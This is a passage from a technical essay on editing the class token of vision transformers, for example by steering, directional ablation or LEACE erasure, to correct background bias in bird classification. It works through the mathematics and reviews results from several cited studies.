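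Many edits change μ. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the class token of every image, so it shifts μ and leaves dᵢ unchanged. Shuffling changes dᵢ but not μ, so a steering vector could still affect accuracy at layer 6 even though shuffling doesn't. Directional ablation removes the part of a token along one direction. The amount removed differs between images, so ablation can change both μ and dᵢ.

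An older experiment came close to testing μ by itself. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, stopped the patches of a ViT-B/16 from attending to the class token in layers 1 to 11. They also ran the class token through the network without patches, which produced the same vector for every image. At layer 12, they replaced the class token with this vector and restored normal attention.

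When the class token had only one attention step to receive information about the image, the network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. The right class was among its top five predictions for 94.18% of images, compared with 97.16% normally. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that the class token captures global information mostly at the last layer.

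This result makes the shuffling result less surprising. If one layer can collect most of the information the classifier needs, a class token shuffled at layer 6 has more than enough layers left to recover. But the 5.6-point loss in accuracy suggests that the earlier layers contribute something, though some of the loss may have occurred because the patches could no longer copy from the class token. A network that can collect this information in one layer when constrained to may also collect it more gradually without that constraint.

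The last layer also spreads class information across the patch tokens. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier to individual patch tokens from that layer, it was right for 75.75% of images on average, and for 80.16% at the best patch position. Like the object patches at the end of the counting model, these tokens contain decodable information but do not affect the prediction.

### The starting value

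The class token's starting value, c₀, is the same for every image, so shuffling it across images would have no effect. Changing that value can still alter the model's accuracy.

Zou, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the CLS Token for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, trained a vision transformer on ordinary photographs and tested it on four unfamiliar kinds of image. The model saw one example of each of five classes and had to sort new images among them. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced the trained class token, c₀, with random numbers and left every other weight unchanged.

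| Test images | Trained c₀ | Random c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 81.22% | 82.54% |
| Satellite photographs | 72.08% | 73.02% |
| Skin lesions | 32.75% | 32.76% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.84% | 22.84% |
| Average | 52.22% | 52.81% |

Almost all the gain comes from the first two datasets. On X-rays, the model barely beat the 20% expected from guessing, so we can learn little from comparing the two versions there. On the photographs it was trained for, discarding c₀ lowered accuracy.

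Zou and colleagues explain this by comparing c₀ with the input patches. In ImageNet-style photographs, c₀ is most similar to blurry regions without fine detail, which are often the background. This may help the model separate an object from its surroundings. In satellite images and X-rays, c₀ is most similar to more or less random regions. They conclude that c₀ stores information about the kind of image the model was trained on.

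They also inserted the class token at later blocks and retrained the model each time. Discarding its trained value then lowered average accuracy by 3.73 points when they inserted it at block 2 (counting from 0) and by 0.73 to 1.61 points at blocks 4 to 10. They take this as a sign that the problem lies in low-level information at the input. A token inserted later also has fewer layers in which to recover from a random start, which may account for part of the difference.

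These results show that the earliest class token, c₀, affects the final prediction. They are compatible with the shuffling study because shuffling tests only image-specific information, and c₀ contains no information about individual photographs. The effect is small, at 0.59 points on average, so it gives no reason to think that the gull's misclassification originated in c₀.

It does suggest a different kind of early edit. *CASP* (2026) adds a learned vector p to the class token before the first layer,

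c̃₀ = c₀ + p

and trains p to counteract the bias of the original training images. Training can take account of everything the later layers do in response, so p doesn't have to survive to the end as a recognisable direction. An engineer who subtracts a hand-made "forest" vector at the input has no such help.

### Credit for early layers

A study of CLIP appears to give early layers a much larger role. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained small networks to imitate the model's feed-forward steps. At each layer, a cross-layer transcoder rewrites the token entering the feed-forward network as a limited set of active features. It then predicts the feed-forward output at layer j by adding up contributions from the features of layer j and of every earlier layer:

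m̂ⱼ = r₁→ⱼ + r₂→ⱼ + … + rⱼ→ⱼ

The share of the credit that goes to layer i is

shareᵢ = (rᵢ→ⱼ · m̂ⱼ) / ‖m̂ⱼ‖²

The shares for one token in one image add up to one, and a contribution that opposes the total has a negative share. For patch tokens, most of the credit at each layer went to that layer. For the class token, the credit was spread over the whole network, and several early layers received at least as much as the last layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final class token combines signals from many layers.

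An edit at those early layers might still not work. The shares describe the last feed-forward output, m₁₂, which is only one term in the final class token, and the transcoders don't model attention, which carries information from the patches to the class token. More importantly, the shares come from unedited runs. If the class token contains "forest" at layer 4 and attention adds "forest" again from the bamboo patches at layer 11, the layer 4 feature will predict the final output well and can be credited for it, even if the model would have reached the same output without that feature.

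Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the shares by removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution from the class token's last feed-forward output for each image. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, this lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 80.54% to 74.86%, while keeping only the four highest-scoring layers left it at 80.48%. On COCO, removing the top layer lowered performance by only about half a point. These contributions clearly matter to the classifier, but the researchers removed them at the last layer, after the early layers had run normally and when no later attention step could restore them. The experiment is therefore further evidence that late changes to the class token take effect.

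Another of their tests says more about early changes. They replaced the real feed-forward outputs with the imitations and let the errors build up from layer to layer. Without any replacement, ViT-B/32 scored 80.42% on ImageNet-100. With one version of the transcoder, the results were:

| Layers replaced | Class token only | Patch tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 80.72% | 80.46% |
| 8–12 | 80.72% | 80.18% |
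| 4–12 | 80.78% | 75.26% |
| 1–12 | 80.86% | 68.74% |

Small errors in the class token did no harm, even when they began at layer 1. Similar replacements in the patches caused a drop of almost 12 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token is robust because its credit is spread over many layers, so an error at one layer matters less. Another possible reason is that accurate patches can keep overwriting the class token's errors with the right information, while nothing comparable repairs the patches. The replacement tokens were close to the originals, so the test doesn't show what a large, deliberate edit would do.

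### When the answer settles

Injecting a class token from another image can have an effect before the last layer, at least when the model predicts the same class for both images. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) applied the classifier of a 24-layer ViT-L/16 to its class token after every layer to find what they call the saturation layer, after which the top class no longer changes. They analysed only images that reached saturation by about layer 20.

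They then chose 200 pairs of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The two images in a pair had the same final top class, but one settled on it at least five layers before the other. They took the early image's class token at its saturation layer and fed it into the next layer of the late image's run. They repeated this with tokens from up to three layers before and after saturation.

Class tokens from before the saturation layer almost never made the late image's prediction settle at the point of injection, while those from the saturation layer or later did so in a high percentage of cases. Lioubashevski and colleagues compare this jump to flipping a switch, after which the model keeps its first choice fixed and starts to determine its second. A simple classifier supports this account. It identified from the class token which of the top five places the model was determining with 63.8%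 accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

The main limitation for the engineer is that the paired images share a class. An injected token that has settled already ranks that class first, and the late image's patches supply evidence for it too, so the answer could easily stay the same without any switch. With the gull, the engineer wants "waterbird" but the bamboo patches supply evidence for "landbird". Huang and Chang tested that kind of disagreement in their counting model and found that the class token outweighed the patches only in the final layers.

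An edit can still change the prediction after the top-ranked class has stopped changing from layer to layer. For example, if "landbird" ranks first from layer 9 onwards, the remaining layers don't change that in a normal run, but editing the class token after layer 12 still can. Layer 9 isn't necessarily the right place to edit, because the patches may by then hold enough evidence to restore the same answer.

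An engineer cannot assume that the layer numbers from these experiments apply to another model. Most of the experiments used base-size networks, and in the giant DINOv2 the class token approaches its final value earlier. The engineer can check directly by copying the class token of a correctly classified waterbird into the model's run on the gull, one layer at a time, and noting where the prediction begins to change. If replacing the whole class token at layer 6 leaves the prediction at "landbird", subtracting only the "forest" part of the gull's token there is unlikely to correct it.

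## What an edit to the final class token can change, in mathematics

An edit made after the last layer can't wear off, because only the classifier comes after it. Its effect is also simple enough to work out exactly. As before, let z be the class token after the final layer normalisation, so that the model computes

logits = Wz + b

### Fixed edits are changes to the classifier

Suppose an engineer adds the same vector v to z for every image. The logits become

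W(z + v) + b = Wz + (b + Wv)

Adding a fixed steering vector v to the final class token z changes the classifier's output from Wz + b to Wz + (b + Wv), so leaving z alone and replacing the biases b with b + Wv would give identical predictions. The product Wv has one number per class and doesn't depend on the image, so the edit gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty. An engineer can compute Wv before running any images to see how much each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes will gain or lose.

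With two classes, the prediction depends only on the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. Adding v shifts this difference by the same amount for every image. If some landbird has a larger difference than the gull before the edit, it still does afterwards, so no choice of v lets the model classify both birds correctly.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, borrowed it from work on language models to correct biased classifiers. Let r be a vector of length one, and subtract the part of z that lies along it:

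z′ = z − r(rᵀz) = (I − rrᵀ)z

Here rᵀz is the dot product of r and z, and I is the identity matrix. The logits become W(I − rrᵀ)z + b. The biases stay the same, but each class's row of weights w becomes w − (w · r)r, so the component of z along r no longer affects the logits. Ablation can change how images rank on a class's logit because the amount it subtracts varies between images. Adding a fixed vector can't change that ranking because it shifts the logit equally for every image.

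Both edits have the form z′ = Az + c, with the same matrix A and vector c for every image. Substituting this into the classifier gives

W(Az + c) + b = (WA)z + (Wc + b)

A fixed edit to the final class token always produces another linear classifier on z, so it can't do better than the best linear classifier that could be trained on z. But estimating one direction for the edit may take less data than training a whole new W.

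### Four groups of birds

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of edit. Suppose z has only two numbers, shape and background. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier computes

score = shape + 2 × background

and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Because the background counts twice as much as the bird, the classifier is right when the two match and wrong when they don't. The gull in the bamboo forest is (1, −1) and scores −1. The table gives the score of each group before and after three edits.

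| Group | No edit | Add (0, 0.75) | Remove (0, 1) | Remove (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | −0.08 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.56 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | 2.5 (wrong) | −1 | 0.56 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.08 (wrong) |

Adding (0, 0.75) moves every image towards "water" and raises every score by 1.5. This corrects the gull but pushes the scores of landbirds on water further in the wrong direction. No single shift can correct both groups, because waterbirds on land need a shift of more than +1 and landbirds on water need one below −1. An engineer who tested the edit only on waterbirds on land would see every error corrected and miss the harm to landbirds on water.

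Removing the direction (0, 1) sets the background to zero. The score then equals the shape number, and all four groups are classified correctly. But the engineer in this example knew in advance which number held the background. In a real class token, the background is likely to be spread over many of the 768 numbers, and the engineer has to estimate its direction from images.

### Estimating the direction

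The obvious estimate is the average z of images with water minus the average z of images with land. Suppose that 87.5% of water images show waterbirds and 87.5% of land images show landbirds. The average shape on water is then 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, and the difference of means is

(0.75, 1) − (−0.75, −1) = (1.5, 2)

The difference includes shape as well as background, because waterbirds and water usually appear together. Its length is 2.5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of this direction with the classifier's weights (1, 2) is 2.2, and removing it changes the weights to

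(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

A waterbird's shape now counts against "waterbird", and the classifier gets all four groups wrong. Its accuracy on such images falls from 87.5% to zero.

The failure depends on how biased the data is. If m is the average shape on water, removing the difference of means leaves a score proportional to

(1 − 2m) × (shape − m × background)

The second factor has the right sign for every group as long as m is below 1. The first factor turns negative when m exceeds 0.5, which happens when more than 75% of water images show waterbirds. With a weaker association, the same edit would correct all four groups. So the method can work on mildly biased data but fail on strongly biased data, where engineers need it most.

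The edited z still contains the shape, but the old classifier uses it with the wrong sign. A classifier trained on the edited vectors could classify all four groups correctly.

Comparing images within one class avoids the problem. The average for waterbirds on water minus the average for waterbirds on land is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which gives the direction (0, 1). Gupta and colleagues compute their "bias vector" this way, from groups with the same class but different backgrounds. This method requires examples of the rare group. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and the engineer would have to use them to estimate an average vector with 768 entries. A real model may also encode the background differently for each class, in which case a direction measured on waterbirds would remove only part of the background from landbirds.

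### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a precise standard for removing a concept such as the background. After the edit, no linear classifier should predict the concept from z better than a constant guess does, under any convex loss, including the usual training loss for classifiers. They call this property linear guardedness and prove that it holds exactly when all groups have the same average vector.

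One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a linear classifier with a convex loss, replacing each vector with the average of its group can't increase the expected loss. If the groups share an average, every image then gets the same vector, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

Many edits meet this standard. Let d be the difference between the average vectors for water and land. Any edit z′ = Az + c gives the two groups the same average if A maps d to zero. LEACE is the edit of this kind that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. With μ for the mean of z and Σ for its covariance matrix, ablation and LEACE compare as follows:

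ablation: z′ = z − d × (dᵀz) / (dᵀd)

LEACE: z′ = z − d × (dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Both subtract a multiple of d, but in LEACE the size of that multiple allows for correlations between the dimensions of z. In the example, with half the images on water, LEACE turns z into (shape − 0.75 × background, 0). The old classifier then gives these scores:

- Waterbird on water: 0.25
- Waterbird on land: 1.75
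- Landbird on water: −1.75
- Landbird on land: −0.25

With this edit, the model classifies all four groups correctly, whereas ablating the same difference of means made it misclassify all four. Yet both edits achieve linear guardedness, which limits what a linear classifier could learn about the background from the edited vectors. This guarantee doesn't cover how the model's existing W classifies those vectors.

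The scores also retain some information about the background. Among waterbirds, the score is 0.25 on water and 1.75 on land, so anyone who knows that the bird is a waterbird can still infer the background from the score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable. When the class and the concept are associated, an edit can't linearly guard the concept both over all images and within each class without also destroying the linear signal that separates the classes.

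To see why, let β be the share of waterbirds among water images minus their share among land images, which is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 here. Linear guardedness requires water and land images to have the same average score. If waterbirds outscore landbirds by D on either background, the extra waterbirds raise the average on water by βD, and the edit must cancel this by lowering the score of every bird on water by βD. In the example, D is 2, so βD is 1.5, the gap between 1.75 and 0.25.

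This penalty falls on the common groups. The gap between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land shrinks from D to (1 − β)D, or from 2 to 0.5. With real, noisy images, some of them will overlap. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, He and colleagues show that a random waterbird on water outscores a random landbird on land with probability

Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

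where Δ is D measured in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 3, the probability that a waterbird outscores a landbird on the same background is about 98%. After erasure with β = 0.75, the probability for the two common groups is only about 70%. An engineer could correct the gull with LEACE and pay for it with newly broken predictions on ordinary ducks.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that erases only the differences within each class. In the example it turns z into (shape, 0.75 × shape), replacing the background with the value predicted from the shape alone. The score becomes 2.5 × shape, which classifies all four groups correctly by a wide margin. They developed the method for privacy and tested it on chest X-rays, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung, the private attribute was a chest tube, and β was about 0.77. Linear classifiers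 regained most of the diagnostic performance they had lost under LEACE, while leakage about tubes within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. Like the simple within-class difference, TC-LEACE needs both labels for the images used to fit it, but not for the images it later edits.

*LEACE* includes a text experiment that fits this analysis. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the class token of BERT, a language model, and predicted people's professions from the result. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors. Linear guardedness over the whole population doesn't control this gap, because the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

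The guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. This matters little for an edit to z, because the classifier applied to z is linear, but it matters more for an edit at an earlier layer, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested stronger, quadratic erasure methods, found that all of them could backfire, and judged LEACE more reliable.

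The guarantee is exact only on the images used to compute d, μ and Σ. On new images the averages will differ slightly, and He and colleagues show that the squared error grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of images.

### Edits before the final normalisation

Researchers often edit the class token in the residual stream, before the final normalisation. Gupta and colleagues remove their direction from every token at every layer, so W(I − rrᵀ)z + b doesn't describe their edit exactly.

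Write c for the class token before the normalisation, c̄ for the mean of its 768 numbers and σ for their standard deviation. With learned factors g and offsets h, the normalisation computes

z = g ⊙ (c − c̄)/σ + h

where ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. Suppose the engineer adds v to c, which changes the standard deviation to σ′. Then

z′ = (σ/σ′)(z − h) + h + g ⊙ (v − v̄)/σ′

where v̄ is the mean of v's numbers. The edit now does two things. It rescales what was already in the token by σ/σ′, and it adds the vector g ⊙ (v − v̄) in an amount that depends on the image. For example, take a v with standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with c. If σ is 2, then σ′ is about 2.24 and the normalisation divides v by that number. If σ is 5, it divides v by about 5.10. The same steering vector thus has more than twice the effect on the first image as on the second.

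Adding v before the normalisation is close to changing the biases only if σ and σ′ vary little between images. Part of v may also have no effect, since adding the same number to all 768 dimensions changes only the mean, which the normalisation subtracts.

Ablation before the normalisation has a similar side effect. Removing a large component usually reduces the standard deviation, so the normalisation enlarges whatever remains. The factors g also stretch some dimensions and shrink others, so a direction measured after the normalisation may be the wrong one to remove before it. It is safest to estimate a direction at the point where the edit will remove it.

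### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Some edits, such as dividing both logits by the same positive number, can't correct a mistake. If the landbird logit is larger than the waterbird logit, it is still larger after the division, so the prediction stays the same and only the probabilities change. Logits of 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 88%. Dividing them by 2 reduces it to 73%, and dividing them by 0.5 raises it to 98%.

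Liang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Attention*, use this kind of division to make a model's confidence more accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. They compute a separate divisor for each image from its final class token z:

s(z) = softplus(w₂ᵀ GELU(W₁z) + b₂) + 0.000001

The calibrated logits are (Wz + b)/s(z), where s(z) is a small two-layer network that uses GELU, a standard nonlinear function, and softplus, which makes the output positive. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 6.89 to 4.09 percentage points.

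Liang and colleagues note that the divisor never changes the top class when the logits are fixed. In their experiments, the accuracy of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.1% to 72.8%, but they trained the divisor together with the rest of the network, which changed the weights and therefore the logits. Adding such a divisor to a finished model would still leave the gull classified as a landbird, though it could lower the model's confidence, perhaps enough for a person to check the image.

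CLIP similarly divides its scores by the length of the image vector u. Adding v to u changes that length, but every class's score is divided by the same length, so the division doesn't affect their ranking. With text vectors tₖ of length one, the top class is the one with the largest u · tₖ + v · tₖ. For the prediction, adding v is therefore again equivalent to changing each class's bias, here by v · tₖ.

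### Edits that depend on the image, and what they can't restore

The divisor s(z) shows that an edit can vary with z. More generally, an engineer can replace z with f(z), where f is any function, and the model then computes

logits = W f(z) + b

For example, f might remove the forest direction only when rᵀz exceeds some threshold. This gives two linear classifiers and a rule for switching between them. If f is a neural network, the result is a neural network classifier on z. Edits like these can separate groups that no linear classifier can, but they must be fitted to data and can overfit like any other complex classifier.

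No matter how complex f is, two images with the same z get the same answer. If the network has lost the detail that distinguishes them, no edit to z can restore it. This follows from the data processing inequality, under which nothing computed from z can contain more information about the image than z does. Belrose and colleagues use the same principle to argue that a model can't use a concept once its hidden states contain no information about it.

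An edit can avoid this limit only if it uses information other than z, such as the patch tokens or the correct label, if the engineer already knows it. An edit at an earlier layer could also make the class token collect different information, if its effect reaches the prediction.

Two photographs will almost never produce exactly the same 768 numbers, but a classifier can learn from the differences only if they are large and regular enough. Researchers can test whether they are by freezing a network and comparing how well different probes perform on its class token and its patch tokens.

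*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) made this comparison for many models. Its attentive probe, a form of attention pooling, uses several learned queries to compute weighted sums of the final patch tokens, then joins the sums into one vector for a linear classifier. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy with that of a linear probe on the class token.

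| Frozen model | Class token, linear probe | Patch tokens, attentive probe |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3, ViT-B/16 | 84.0% | 84.4% |

The masked autoencoder gains nearly eight points, probably because its training doesn't act directly on the class token. The gains are much smaller for the models whose training shapes a vector for the whole image. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar contrast with a probe that learns the order in which to read the patches. In tests on bird species and car models, DINOv2's class token dominated the readout, while masked autoencoders benefited from the learned order.

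The attentive probe's advantage over the linear probe comes from selecting the right patches, not from its extra weights. A smaller attentive probe reached 70.3% on the masked autoencoder with about a quarter as many weights as the linear probe, while a plain average of the patches reached only 66.7%. The queries that contributed most to accuracy concentrated on the labelled object. Still, the class token might contain the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

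Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) address that doubt with nonlinear probes in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They used a small neural network as the classifier for every readout. Each image showed one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, and the classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. They then swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which changed the right answer but kept the overall mix of colours and shapes. A readout counted as correct only if it was right both before and after the swap.

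With the model's own summary vector, the classifier succeeded on 3.2% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A single learned query over the patch tokens raised this to 93.5%, and averaging only the patches at the target's known location gave 99.3%. The summary vector encoded colour and shape, since accuracy was at least 99.6% when the target appeared alone. The classifier failed on the pairs because the swap changed the vector too little compared with variation in the other objects.

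For a plain average, Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If a change affects M of N patches, the average moves by about

(M/N) × the mean change in those patches

With 729 patches, a change to one barely affects the average. Their main model was SigLIP, which pools its patches and has no class token, so the figures don't measure a class token directly. But they report the same pattern for CLIP, and on photographs the learned query again did much better than the summary vector (17.0% of pairs against 3.8%).

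Chest X-rays test class tokens more directly. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) blurred an 8 × 8 pixel square in 1,024 × 1,024 images. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random altered image above a random unaltered one. For all five frozen models, four of which have a class token, linear probes on the image vector scored between 0.500 and 0.503, which is no better than guessing. A convolutional network trained to look at the blurred spot reached 0.983 on one dataset, so the pixels did contain the evidence.

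On real lesions, linear probes on the patches inside a marked box reached an AUC of at least 0.899 for every model and lesion type. This probably overstates how well such probes would work in practice, because a radiologist had already drawn the box. The comparison regions were random boxes of the same size from other images, so differences in where the boxes lay in the chest could also have raised the AUC.

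An edit to z is therefore more likely to help the bird classifier when the deciding detail is large. If a gull fills much of the photograph, z probably encodes its shape, and an edit can make the classifier rely more on that shape. If the answer depends on the colour of the gull's legs, z may no longer contain that information.

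## Adding or removing a fixed direction

In an example with only two numbers, an engineer can see which one holds the background and remove it. In a trained network, the engineer has to estimate the direction from photographs and choose which layer and tokens to edit. The results depend heavily on these choices and on the kind of mistake the edit is meant to correct.

### One direction for a known bias

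Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on three biased image datasets and then tried to correct them without further training. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the model has to recognise blond hair and gender is the irrelevant cue, and UTKFace, where it has to recognise gender and age is the irrelevant cue. For Waterbirds, the simpler version of their method works like this:

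1. Run the network on training images of one class, such as waterbirds, and record the class token at every layer.
2. At each layer, average the class tokens of the over-represented group (waterbirds on water) and of the under-represented group (waterbirds on land). Subtract the second average from the first, which gives one candidate vector per layer.
3. Test each candidate on validation images and keep the most effective one, scaled to length one. Call it r.
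4. On new images, ablate r from every token at every layer, including the patch tokens.

The direction comes from the class token, but the method edits more than one token. The paper's discussion of the results is inconsistent with this, since it describes the ablation as applied to the class token.

The difference matters for the gull because ablating every token also stops the bamboo patches from supplying "forest" to the class token again, at least the part along r. Gupta and colleagues don't report editing the class token alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit that would keep.

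They also tested a version with a separate vector for each layer and token position. In a network the size of ViT-B/16, that would mean 12 × 197 = 2,364 vectors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and source of the vector | No edit | One vector | One vector per layer and position | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, from waterbirds | 62.46% (89.43%) | 75.9% (92.3%) | 78.19% (93.18%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
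| Waterbirds, from landbirds | 62.46% (89.43%) | 76.5% (94.1%) | 83.95% (92.49%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA, from blond people | 47.8% (94.9%) | 64.84% (94.15%) | 62.22% (93.47%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| UTKFace, from men | 74.3% (84.5%) | 79.67% (88.20%) | 50.98% (74.37%) | 81.6% (85.9%) |
| UTKFace, from women | 74.3% (84.5%) | 76.50% (86.09%) | 47.11% (79.16%) | 81.6% (85.9%) |

On Waterbirds, the better single vector closed about half the gap between the unedited network and group DRO, the retraining method of Sagawa and colleagues. The fuller edit closed about three quarters. On CelebA, the single vector closed about two fifths. These comparisons are rough because Gupta and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier work instead of retraining their own networks with the method. The group DRO figure they used for Waterbirds, 91.4%, is also well above the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues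 reached with the version described earlier.

Gupta and colleagues call the one-vector version single-layer ablation and write that it improves worst-group accuracy the most. That is true for CelebA and UTKFace, but on Waterbirds the fuller edit did better with both vectors.

The fuller edit is also riskier. On UTKFace, it reduced worst-group accuracy to 47.11%, which is worse than guessing between two genders. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the collapse. One possible reason is that the edit applies many vectors, each estimated separately and with its own errors. A vector for a patch position also depends on what appears at that position in a small group of images.

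On Waterbirds, the landbird vectors worked better than the waterbird vectors, although waterbirds on land are usually the worst group. This suggests that the network encodes the background similarly for both classes, so a direction measured on one can help the other. The landbird vectors may also be more accurate, because the training set has about three times as many landbirds on water as waterbirds on land.

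On CelebA, the single vector helped the worst group a great deal but reduced average accuracy by 0.75 points. That average must be over images rather than groups, since four groups could not average 94.9% if one of them were at 47.8%. The vector therefore broke more predictions than it corrected. Gupta and colleagues don't count newly broken predictions, so the losses on individual images could be much larger than the net figure.

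The method requires no training, but it does require class and background labels for the images used to compute the vector. Choosing the layer by worst-group accuracy requires the same labels for the validation images. Vectors from the middle and later layers worked best.

Some of the paper's other figures look wrong. For MultiNLI, a text dataset, the row for the unedited model is identical to the one for CelebA, and one edit's average accuracy (72.99%) is lower than its worst-group accuracy (77.67%), which is impossible. The image results contain no such contradiction, but they would be more convincing if they were independently replicated.

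### Which token to edit

*Parameter-Efficient Interventions for Enhanced Model Merging* (Osial, Marczak and Zieliński, 2024) directly compares edits at different tokens for improving model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned networks into one network that can do all their tasks. The experiments used CLIP's ViT-B/32 and eight datasets, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. The eight separate networks averaged 90.5% accuracy, but a strong existing merging method reached only 80.1%, because the merged network's internal vectors differ from those of the separate networks.

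To reduce this difference, Osial and colleagues trained a small correction for each task in each of the 12 layers. If a is the output of the attention step for a token, the correction replaces it with

a′ = a + W₂ᵀ(W₁a + b − W₂a)

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned. In the comparison of tokens, the correction had rank 4, which means it could change a only along four directions. Training moved the merged network's outputs towards those of the separate network for the task, using test images without their labels.

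| Token corrected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 89.49% |
| All tokens | 88.92% |
| First token only | 88.79% |
| Last token only | 88.79% |
| Middle token only | 88.57% |
| Patch tokens | 70.82% |

Correcting only the class token worked best, and correcting the patch tokens as well slightly reduced accuracy. Correcting only the patch tokens made the merged network worse than leaving it uncorrected. This is good evidence that a trained edit can have a large effect through the class token.

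But correcting the class token was less than one point better than correcting a single token in the middle of the sequence. The middle token represents one patch, so its correction has to reach the class token through attention. Part of each gain may also come from the proportions in which Osial and colleagues merged the networks, which they adjusted at the same time. That adjustment is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since it improved a competing method by less than a point.

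They also tried a much simpler correction that adds the same learned vector to a for every image in a task. It reached 88.39%, only about a point below the versions that depend on the image. This is a steering vector in each layer, so well-trained fixed vectors can correct a large error. However, this error affects a whole task, and the user has to know which task an image belongs to. Training also relies on a separate network that already gives good answers, and an engineer who had such a network for the gull would have less need to correct the old one.

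The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of a single token. With rank-1 corrections, editing all 12 layers gave 88.83% accuracy. Editing three layers spread through the network gave 87.20%, compared with 85.65% for the last three. Editing one middle layer gave 85.48%, while editing only the last gave 79.50%, slightly less than no correction. On traffic signs, a correction in the last layer reduced accuracy from 92% to 85%.

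The success of middle-layer edits is consistent with the shuffling experiments, because those left the average class token unchanged. Training can also find a vector whose effect later layers will preserve or amplify. In the last layer, by contrast, a rank-1 correction can only move each image's attention output along one line before the final feed-forward step. The best layer varied between tasks. For SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it was one of the last.

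### Shifting towards the training average

Fog and camera blur cause a different kind of mistake from a misleading background, because they can affect every photograph. Test-time adaptation methods try to correct for such changes using only the new, unlabelled images. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FOA, which includes a simple shift of the final class token.

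Let μ_train be the average final class token over ordinary images and μ_test the average over the new images. FOA replaces each final class token z with

z′ = z + (μ_train − μ_test)

It updates μ_test after every batch, giving the batch's average a weight of 0.1 and the old estimate a weight of 0.9. Estimating μ_train takes as few as 32 unlabelled images. Because the shift comes after the last layer, it is equivalent to changing the classifier's biases after every batch.

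Niu and colleagues tested a ViT-Base on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The shift alone raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 59.1%. Processing 50,000 images took 120 seconds with the shift and 119 without. But the model's confidence became less reliable, with the gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 10.5 to 12.7 points.

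The complete method did much better, with an accuracy of 66.3% and a confidence gap of 3.2 points. Most of that gain came from three extra input tokens, called prompts, which gave an accuracy of 65.4% even without the shift. For each batch, FOA tries 28 sets of prompts and scores them higher when they make the model confident and bring the class tokens' averages and spreads at every layer close to their usual values. Niu and colleagues also updated the weights of the normalisation layers for the same goal, which reached 70.5%. Editing the final class token takes almost no extra computation, but it gives only a small part of the improvement that adaptation can achieve.

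Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, simplified the shift further by leaving out μ_train:

z′ = z − μ_test

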